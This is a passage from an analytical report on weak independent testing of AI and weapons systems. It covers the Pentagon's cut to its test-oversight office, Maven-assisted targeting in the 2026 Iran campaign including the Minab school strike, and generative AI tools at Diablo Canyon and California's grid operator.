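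Hegseth claimed the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, about four-fifths of the $377 million or so that CBS News reported the office cost to run. Salaries could account for little of that, since 100 civilian posts would cost $25 million even at a generous $250,000 each. Most of the saving had to come from contracts and other activities, particularly from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that did much of the office's analysis and kept its test data. Hegseth gave no breakdown, and the lawmakers were still asking for one in August 2026.

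News reports gave very different figures for the staff cut. The best source for sorting them out is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* both quote staffing figures from the audit's briefing slides. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* gives the count of 94, which dates from the time of the order.

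| What the figure counts | Before | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts (Military Times, from GAO) | 126 | 30 |
| Civilian posts actually filled (Breaking Defense, from GAO) | 106 | at most 30 |
| Civilian employees (CBS News) | 118 | 30 |
| Authorised civilian posts, added up from a table by section (GAO) | 89 | 30 |
| All staff, including military (Defense One) | 94 | 45 |

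The office therefore lost 96 posts, but 20 were already empty, so the cut removed about 76 working civilians. The "more than 50 per cent" reported in early coverage is the fall in total staff, including military staff, most of whom stayed.

Two discrepancies remain. GAO's table lists the office's sections after the reorganisation, so the missing 37 posts may have belonged to sections that no longer existed, though GAO does not explain the gap. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counts 82 civilians among the 94 staff, well short of 106. Some of the difference might be civilians on loan from the services, whom Hegseth's order sent back.

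The office has since recovered a little. GAO's table shows 45 civilian posts in January 2026, 50% above Hegseth's limit but about a third of the original 126.

### What the auditors found

From January to June 2026, GAO's auditors compared the office's staffing and structure before and after the order, read documents from the office and the Institute for Defense Analyses, and interviewed officials. They did not test any weapons or re-examine the office's judgements. Their evidence is good on what the office has lost, but much weaker on whether any weapon is worse as a result.

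The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years in which it ranged from 237 to 266. Not all of the drop was due to the cut. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that the office dropped a bunker-busting bomb from the list after the weapon worked as intended in the June 2025 strikes on Iran. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) reported that the office had also stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new XM7 rifle. That decision is harder to justify, because a rifle that failed in combat was one of the reasons Congress created the office.

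Each person has more work, even though the list of programmes is shorter. Before the order, the office had about two programmes for every authorised civilian post, or three on the lower count of posts. It now has almost four. The action officers, who assess individual programmes, told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They singled out electronic warfare as a gap. They have some reason to stress the damage, having lost colleagues, but the staffing figures support them.

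After the contracts ended, action officers also had trouble getting at the office's test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses ran the central store. The office lost secure rooms too, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

The office's legal duties do not explicitly cover the middle tier of acquisition, a streamlined route for building prototypes or fielding equipment within five years. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more programmes on this route, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110. Action officers feared that the services could use this route, or other rapid prototyping schemes, to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but they did not show that any service had done so. In a separate assessment in July, GAO found that the department was using the route more and that some programmes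 had started on it with immature technology.

GAO made no formal recommendations this time. It left Congress to consider whether to write middle-tier programmes into the office's duties, whether the Director has enough say over staffing, and whether the department should own its test data store. Congress had already responded to the cut in December 2025, when it required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job and to fund contracts with research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. That reverses at least part of the order, and probably part of the saving. Congress also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

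According to the lawmakers' letter, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. The law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of each report but does not explicitly require it to post that version online.

### Is the office redundant?

The department's defence of the cut was that it removed "redundancy in the defense acquisition system", in the words that MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* quotes. The services have large test organisations of their own. They carry out the tests and write the first evaluation, and the office then writes another. A former senior defence official told Defense One that a smaller office was therefore unlikely to mean less safe equipment. (The article's subtitle attributes this view to "former officials", but the text cites only one, unnamed.)

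The office's results for fiscal 2025 are the best available check on this argument, since two-thirds of that year came before the order. The office assessed the testing of 26 systems and judged 16 tests adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate, about the usual proportions. More than a third of the tests therefore had significant gaps. Common reasons were that the tested version did not match the one going to the troops, or that a service had fielded equipment before operational testing. Some gaps arose because test ranges cannot reproduce a modern war, which the services' own testers would already know. Still, if the office were merely repeating the services' work, it should have found far fewer gaps.

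The office also judged only four of 11 systems fully effective in operation, and three of 13 fully suitable, meaning reliable, safe and supportable in the field. Over the previous nine years, the rates were 53 and 48 per cent respectively. The samples are too small to prove a decline, and the office did not compare its verdicts with the services' own.

The former official added that a change in testing standards would be more serious than a loss of staff, and that the order did not appear to change the standards. Seven months later, section 218 did change them, at least for software. The argument also depends on the services keeping their testers, but the lawmakers' letter refers to the services reducing their test capabilities too. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations to improve the department's test policies, which often failed to bring testers in early. The department fully accepted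 seven but, according to the letter, had acted on none by August.

The critics have not proved their case either. Robert Behler, who ran the office in Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires, "especially the annual report". The office did produce the report, about two months late. GAO credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes, and Military Times notes that the auditors confirmed no case of a weapon reaching troops with a problem that the office had missed. But the office cannot find problems in weapons it no longer examines, so the lack of confirmed cases will become less reassuring the longer the office stays small.

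### An Army prototype seven weeks after the contract

A quick check on a fast programme can find serious faults. In July 2025 the Army awarded $99.6 million to a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) in less than a year. The team includes Palantir and Microsoft. The platform connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and Defense News' *Anduril wins $100M deal to build US Army's next-gen C2 ecosystem* (2025) called the effort one of the Army's top modernisation priorities.

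On 5 September, seven weeks after the Army announced the award, Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) carries Reuters' account of the memo. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed to be assessed. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access without being detected, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

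Chiulli also blamed the pace, describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The public learned of the memorandum only because Breaking Defense obtained a copy.

The replies did not really dispute the memorandum. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said the team had dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which does not rule out flaws in the applications running alongside it. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the review as part of a process for sorting and fixing such flaws. If they are right, the review worked as it should, because it found the faults in a prototype, early enough to fix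 them cheaply.

A demonstration on the firing range would not have found these problems, because a system can be very fast and still let the wrong people read its data. That same September, Anduril publicised an exercise in which soldiers used its software to fire 26 live howitzer missions and were much faster than crews on the older system.

Chiulli works for the Army, not the test office, so this was local evaluation. It covered security but not whether the system gives commanders correct information. But an authorizing official can refuse to let a system onto a network, a stronger power than the Director has when a system tests badly.

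The programme continued. In December 2025 Congress was considering a draft of the defence act that would have withheld half the programme's development money until it was proven to work, according to The Washington Times (2025). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that, by August 2026, Army officials were saying that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Chiulli had found these checks missing. The evidence that they work comes from the Army itself, which now calls the platform ready to scale and has requested $904 million for 2027 to expand it. Army Times' *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* quotes Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, saying that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough".

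### The office's capacity to test AI

DOT&E had been preparing to test AI before the cut. In its *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024, the office reported that it had resolved all comments on a manual for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and expected to publish it by early fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2025 it completed work for a Senate committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. Then the reorganisation abolished the section that handled strategy, policy and emerging technologies. The office added staff for cyber and space faster than for most other fields, but GAO's table of its current sections doesn't list a separate section for AI.

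The opening chapters of the office's 2025 annual report discuss AI mostly in terms of what testers lack. Measuring an AI-enabled system's performance and risk takes a lot of data, and the department needs people skilled in software integration and data analysis to handle it. It also needs simulated test ranges for autonomous systems, because testers cannot safely stage enough situations on live ranges. The office wants to measure how AI affects the people using it, including their workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do so. Benchmark scores and the usage figures Hegseth has asked for would not measure these effects.

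The office plans to study the department's remaining test workforce to find out which skills were lost in the recent reductions. Hegseth's order cites an internal study that recommended the figure of 30 civilians, but he did not publish the study, and the lawmakers have asked to see the analysis behind the cut.

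## Maven Smart System: AI-assisted targeting at wartime scale

Maven Smart System is a platform that US forces use to find targets, choose weapons for them and track the strikes. Its main developer is Palantir, the software company in the Army prototype team. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Maven throughout the 38-day air campaign against Iran in 2026.

### From sensor to strike

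The fullest public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. A strike goes through roughly these steps:

1. Maven collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted communications and written reports. Central Command's version had 179 sources in 2024.
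2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
3. Maven shows the detections on one map, together with other intelligence. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can have it list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.
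4. The user picks a target. An algorithm proposes aircraft or missiles and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A person decides whether to strike and gives the order in the same software.
6. Sensors show the damage, and Maven can turn the damage reports into a new target list within minutes.

Targets get onto the list in two ways. A truck seen in drone footage is added through the yellow box in step 2. A naval headquarters usually comes from a database that intelligence staff have built over years, along with a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, and less with fixed ones that the military has already identified. Even a perfect detector would not correct a wrong entry in the database.

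Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects Maven to a commercial language model, so that analysts can ask questions in plain English, search documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and get draft plans. During the Iran campaign the model was Anthropic's Claude, although the Pentagon was by then in dispute with the company.

Reports differ on how much Claude had to do with choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. Two sources told the Washington Post that Maven combined with Claude suggested and ranked hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*. Both accounts could be right, because the Post's sources were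 describing the combined system, and older parts of Maven may have produced the suggestions.

### From a pilot project to a permanent programme

Project Maven began in 2017 with a Pentagon team of about 45 people. US drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the team wanted software to review the footage first. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

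The military began using Maven's detection models before they were finished. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, reports that the models were in use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017. It also describes a 2019 raid in the Syrian village of Barisha, where Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third. The survivor says that they were farm workers on their way home; the US military rejected his claim. Even if he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not identify the people inside.

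Maven grew quickly once it worked as a general planning tool. The ceiling on Palantir's contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, when the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. Palantir says that number doubles every six months, and CSIS uses this rate to estimate about 80,000 users by 2026. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The department's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system.

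By September every US combatant command was using Maven, and the department was adding logistics, supply and budget data to it. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports a speech by Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, the office in charge of the 30-day rule and now of Maven. Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. This is convenient for staff, but it also means that one fault can affect many more decisions.

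### NATO's six-month purchase

NATO bought its own version in 2025. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, confirms that the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system. The agency closed the deal on 25 March. In mid-April, it expected NATO's operational command to start using Maven within 30 days.

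*NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) cites a representative of NATO's military headquarters, who said that the allies had agreed to a direct award and that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member countries. Use by nine armed forces is some evidence that the software runs reliably, but it doesn't show how often its users strike the wrong target.

NATO's yearly exercise to check whether members' systems work together was an obvious occasion to test Maven, and in 2025 it fell in the same quarter as the system's planned launch. An official told Rozouvan that Maven would appear there as a demonstration, but NATO would not officially test it alongside the other systems, for technical reasons. The official hoped Maven would be more involved in 2026. NATO may have tested Maven elsewhere, but it had committed to the purchase before the 2025 exercise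 and planned to have the system in use by May.

Sylvia, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), called six months "insane by defence standards". He said that buying, certifying and deploying software typically takes years, and that the software is usually out of date by then. That is a fair reason to buy quickly, but it does not explain why certification has to come after the purchase. Some time after the system reached two NATO headquarters, Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

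### The count of targets in Iran

The campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used Maven to do it, according to a Washington Post story carried by The News, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). On 8 April the White House reported more than 13,000 targets over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

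These figures count targets that US forces hit. The Post, citing two unnamed sources, reported that Maven suggested "hundreds" of targets during planning. Kane and Chaudhry conflate targets hit with targets suggested when they write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. They also refer to 13,000 strikes, but the White House counted targets, and forces can fire several missiles at one target.

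Officials have said less on the record than many headlines suggest. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that "advanced AI tools" helped his staff sift through data in seconds. Stanley said in May that the operation "leveraged" Maven to conduct its strike missions, which could mean anything from choosing a target to displaying it on a map. When Breaking Defense asked for specific examples from Iran for *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, the Pentagon declined. It instead said that classified use of Maven had risen 89 per cent month on month and that peak daily use of its language models had reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that such models read and write. Al-Monitor (2026) openly relied on inference in April, writing that "it can be assumed" that Maven's speed had played a central role.

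Claims about how much faster Maven made the war also vary. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. They also cite Manson's book for the claim that the programme has raised the rate to 5,000 targets in a day, far more than the official totals for Iran imply. The number of available aircraft and missiles also limits the pace of a campaign, so none of these comparisons isolates the software's contribution.

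### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Other counts put the death toll as high as 175. The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall went up between them some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

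Central Command ordered an inquiry in March. The Pentagon has not released the report, but officials involved in the inquiry described it to Bloomberg, whose investigation appears in Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described a series of failures:

- The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but had logged them in a system that was not connected to that database.
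- The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and with Maven much of that work took several minutes.
- The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.
- Some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why they expected this.
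- Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

The Pentagon has not publicly established any role for AI in the strike, but unnamed officials say its investigators found that overreliance on AI contributed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The reporting also doesn't show that a detection model misidentified the building, because people had applied the wrong label years earlier.

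Officials gave a different explanation in March, when they told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error in wartime. Semafor's sources agreed. The two accounts are compatible. The stale entry was a human failure, while the later account concerns why nobody caught it, and the staff's trust in Maven may have contributed to that.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to rely on them for things the contract does not promise. The city governments had the same gap, with staff and vendors each thinking that checking was the other's job. After the strike, Palantir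 added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said it has already caught some anomalies. Such a check was evidently feasible, and a pre-war test with a few out-of-date records planted among the targets could have revealed that Maven lacked it.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed war crimes in the Minab strike and in a second attack the same day, in Lamerd. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* puts the dead in Lamerd at 22. The mission, whose findings are not binding, said that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

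By mid-October, officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. But Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Both the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 defence act contain language to force the report's release.

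### Automation bias and the minutes per target

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or on its failure to raise an alert, instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students carry out a simulated flight task while watching a set of gauges for events that needed a response. Some had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid.

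Some students also followed a wrong recommendation that the gauges contradicted. But the missed events are closer to what officials described at Central Command, where staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The behaviour of students in a laboratory is weak evidence of how officers act in war, because training might make officers more careful, while fatigue and hurry could make them less so.

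A rough calculation shows how little time reviewers may have had for each target. It assumes 20 reviewers, because the staffing for Iran is not public. That number comes from an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS, in which an Army corps using Maven had a targeting cell of about 20. If all 20 worked for 24 hours straight, they would have 28,800 minutes between them, or just under 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. In two 12-hour shifts of ten people each, they would have about 14 minutes per target. If two people on those shifts had to check each target independently, each could spend about seven minutes on it.

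| Assumed reviewers, in two 12-hour shifts | Minutes per target, one check each | Minutes per target, two checks each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 7 |
| 50 | 36 | 18 |
| 200 | 144 | 72 |

The calculation also assumes that all the reviewing happens on the day of the strikes. Planners chose at least some of the first day's targets in advance, and a team of 20 with a week to prepare would have about 100 minutes for each. But how reviewers use the time matters more than how much they have. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch at the Minab school. A reviewer could have opened it and seen them in less than 14 minutes, but would have had little reason to open it if they expected Maven to flag any problem.

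### Who tested Maven, and what is public

Stanley says his own office, the CDAO, tests the algorithms, but Breaking Defense reports no results from those tests. The CDAO also runs Maven, and Hegseth judges it on how fast it deploys AI, so the tests are done in-house by the office with the most to gain from a good score. The Pentagon's independent test office would be better placed to test Maven, if it has the staff and the programme is on its oversight list.

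Most of the public evidence is about speed. The exercise assessment found that the Army cell of about 20 people could match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, but CSIS gives no error rate for either cell. An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but offers no accuracy figures to support this. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested, and names Maven among its examples.

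The public accuracy figures for Maven are old. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, and still cited by Air Force Times in 2026, showed that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures predate the addition of Claude, and CSIS reports that performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. The figures also do not distinguish between missing a tank and labelling a tractor as a tank, although only the second error puts a farmer at risk.

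The number of strikes Maven has assisted since 2017 remains classified, according to Shabibi. This limits his analysis of Maven's early years in Somalia, which found more civilian harm after the software's introduction and no evidence that it reduced harm. Without knowing which strikes involved Maven, outsiders cannot tell whether it caused the rise, prevented a larger one or made no difference. The Pentagon has this information and could compare strikes made with and without Maven.

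Security approval is the step that delays software. Stanley said in September that permission to test and operate on the department's networks was one of the "clear bottlenecks", and that going from a call for proposals to authorization "could be 18 months". His office is trying out AI to shorten the process. Choosing a vendor used to take months and can now take less than ten days. A five-minute video on the department's online marketplace satisfies the requirement for competition.

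### The military's reply

Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, and Cooper has said that humans keep the final authority over what to hit and when. Stanley adds that people and machines both make mistakes, and that each can catch the other's. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) discusses the Minab strike alongside two earlier disasters in Afghanistan: a 2015 attack on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians whom US forces had misidentified. The older targeting process also made errors, so a fair test of Maven would compare the error rates of the two.

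Faster analysis could well reduce errors. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are probably rhetorical, but if they are roughly right, software that collects the data could give analysts several times as long to check each target. They would get that time only if commanders kept the number of targets about the same. In Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and the department had already dismissed most of the people whose job was to look for civilians.

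## Generative AI at a nuclear plant and in grid operations

Energy operators in California have given generative AI much more limited tasks than Central Command gave Maven. Engineers at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant use it to search documents, and the operator of most of the state's grid has tried it on requests to take equipment out of service. Neither tool controls equipment, so the danger is that someone will act on a wrong or incomplete answer.

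### Document search at Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that owns the plant, has about 2 billion pages of records on it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* reports that staff spend an estimated 15,000 hours a year looking for documents, roughly the working time of seven or eight people, and that a problem with a single valve once took 181 working days to investigate.

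PG&E bought a tool called Neutron Enterprise from Atomic Canyon, a local start-up founded in 2023. Its search model converts each passage and the engineer's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A search for a "stuck valve" can therefore find a report of a valve that "failed to close". The tool also generates short summaries of the documents. Atomic Canyon trained the search model on 53 million pages of public records from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because off-the-shelf models had handled the industry's jargon poorly.

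The purchase took six to eight months. Formal talks began in spring 2024, the vendor's staff shadowed plant workers for a few weeks, and the companies announced a deal in November, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025). The article mentions no rival bidder. Nellis reported for Reuters in *California's only nuclear plant to use AI* that the companies did not disclose the price.

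PG&E first gave the tool public regulatory documents and planned to add the plant's own records later. It runs on processors at the plant with no cloud connection, so sensitive documents stay on site. Staff have used it regularly since August 2025, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026).

Atomic Canyon announced in September 2024 that it had finished testing its own models. Oak Ridge, a federal laboratory, supplied supercomputer time and is a development partner, so it isn't an outside evaluator either. PG&E reports higher productivity, but there seem to be no public figures on how often the search misses relevant records or the summaries are wrong.

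The only outside scrutiny came from the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed group that learned of the deal from the press. Its representative visited twice in the following two months, and the committee concluded it had no safety concerns. In December 2025 PG&E demonstrated the tool to one of the committee's consultants, Richard McWhorter. He found no significant concerns, but advised the committee to review PG&E's AI plans frequently because the technology could affect safety. The committee has no stake in the sale, but it relied on interviews and demonstrations and did not test the tool against known answers. It also became involved after the deal, and according to CPUC, the state's utilities regulator, its powers are to inspect, report and recommend.

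PG&E says that the tool may not make decisions and that staff must check what it finds. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's founder, told The Markup there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running a nuclear plant "right now". The companies set these limits themselves and can change them. The PG&E director in charge of the project told Oak Ridge that he next wanted to use the tool in developing procedures, training and assessments. In 2024 executives at both companies told Utility Dive that it could eventually play a more direct part in plant operations.

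### How a search tool can affect safety

Lauderdale argues that document search carries little risk because a worker who cannot find something can go back to the old databases and paper files. That is true if the worker notices that something is missing. But a search by meaning returns the closest passages it can find, and the worker can't tell from a page of plausible results that a more important passage was left out.

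Suppose an engineer planning work on a valve asks the tool for the valve's history. The tool finds nine reports but misses a tenth, which lowered the valve's pressure limit after an inspector found a crack. Its summary of the nine reports is accurate, but the engineer writes a work order with the old limit. The Markup points out that a bad summary does not alter the documents, but this protects only workers who open the right document. The students in Skitka's flight experiment made a similar mistake when they assumed nothing was wrong because the computer gave no alert.

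Small error rates add up when a job depends on several records. If a tool finds each relevant record 95 per cent of the time, and its misses are independent, it will find all ten records needed for a job only about 60 per cent of the time (these figures are hypothetical). Citations help a reader catch an invented statement, but not a missing record. People searching by hand also miss records, perhaps more of them. PG&E could compare the two by giving both the tool and its staff old investigations for which it already knows the relevant documents.

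### When the nuclear regulator's rules apply

The NRC regulates software according to what it does. Its quality assurance rule, Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, covers equipment that prevents or limits reactor accidents, and the work that affects that equipment's safety functions. Software that shuts down the reactor or starts emergency cooling must therefore go through documented design, checking and testing. A separate cybersecurity rule covers digital systems connected with safety, security and emergency response.

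An office search engine with no link to such systems generally falls outside these rules, but if the engineer uses one of its summaries in a safety calculation or a maintenance procedure, the plant must control and check that work as if she had found the information by hand. Using the tool to develop procedures, as planned, would bring its output much closer to regulated work, even if the tool itself stayed outside the rules.

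The companies' dealings with the NRC fit this reading. Lauderdale said Atomic Canyon had no official relationship with the regulator and briefed it voluntarily. PG&E says its data storage meets all federal requirements for nuclear information, but those requirements, like GenAI.mil's security certificates, do not cover accuracy.

A report the NRC commissioned from the Southwest Research Institute in October 2024 found fewer than 100 AI-related gaps in its regulations, but no practical outside standards to help fill them. A month later the NRC's inspector general listed AI among the agency's nine major challenges. As of April 2025, The Markup could not tell whether AI would remain a priority under Trump. The distinction between AI that advises and AI that controls also matters for the joint government guidance on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or controls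 physical equipment, and for the EU's duties on AI safety components in electricity supply.

### From one plant to most of the fleet

On 18 August 2026 Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that a second product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), was available to plants across North America after a six-month pilot. Neutron searches one plant's own files, while NIVA searches the industry's shared knowledge, including reports of past problems at other plants. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum's report that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered the chance to integrate AI into their operations this year, and that most had taken it. Describing a search assistant as part of operations overstates its role, but Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting feature to guide staff through technical questions, which is closer to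 telling them what to do. It planned to pilot the feature later in 2026.

In September 2025, a month after regular use began at Diablo Canyon, the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* reported that the industry still had no standard benchmarks for such AI tools and that the vendor was working with Idaho National Laboratory on ways to measure them. Because the vendor is helping to design the measure, it is less independent than a test the laboratory wrote alone.

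Atomic Canyon calls the NIVA pilot successful and says that users have started to see benefits. A plant manager could not learn from either claim how often the assistant overlooks a relevant incident. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked on NIVA with the company. These industry bodies have the expertise to judge it, but their evaluation would not be external because they helped develop it.

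### The grid operator's outage assistant

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) balances electricity supply and demand for about 80 per cent of the state. Companies that own power lines and generators send it requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance, and report unexpected failures. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, written by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan for CAISO, explains that engineers use these records to study whether the rest of the grid can cope without the equipment. It compares this checking to airport security, where a single error can have serious consequences.

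For example, two lines may supply the same town. A request for work on the first line lists Tuesday as the finishing date, but the crew needs until Thursday. An operator who trusts that date could approve work on the second line for Wednesday, leaving the town with neither line in service.

CAISO's pilot tool, Genie, looks for anomalies in new requests, identifies the parts of the grid they affect, and recommends next steps based on procedures and similar past cases. Operators make the final decision. The vendor, Open Access Technology International (OATI), designed the system and chose the models together with CAISO. CAISO already used OATI's outage software, which makes a new OATI tool easier to connect but also harder for a rival to replace.

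The testing was better organised than in most purchases described so far. OATI trained Genie's models on CAISO's past outages and procedures, then wrote artificial test cases. By July 2025, CAISO's operators were testing each of the tool's four AI agents separately, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Testing them separately shows whether a bad recommendation came from a misread date or a misapplied procedure. The artificial cases are less informative because they include only the mistakes their writers thought of.

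The evaluation was local, but a bad result could have stopped the project. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described benefits that would follow only "if the prototype meets its performance targets", and said that any new AI capability would need testing, review and executive approval. They did not publish the targets. CAISO aimed to have the pilot working within its systems by December 2025, but does not appear to have announced the results or said whether operators now use Genie routinely.

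### A benchmark of power-sector questions

EPRI, whose members include the utilities that buy these tools, has tested general-purpose language models on questions from the sector and published the first results in December 2025. The test had more than 2,100 questions, according to Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs*. EPRI says 94 experts wrote and reviewed them, covering 35 fields.

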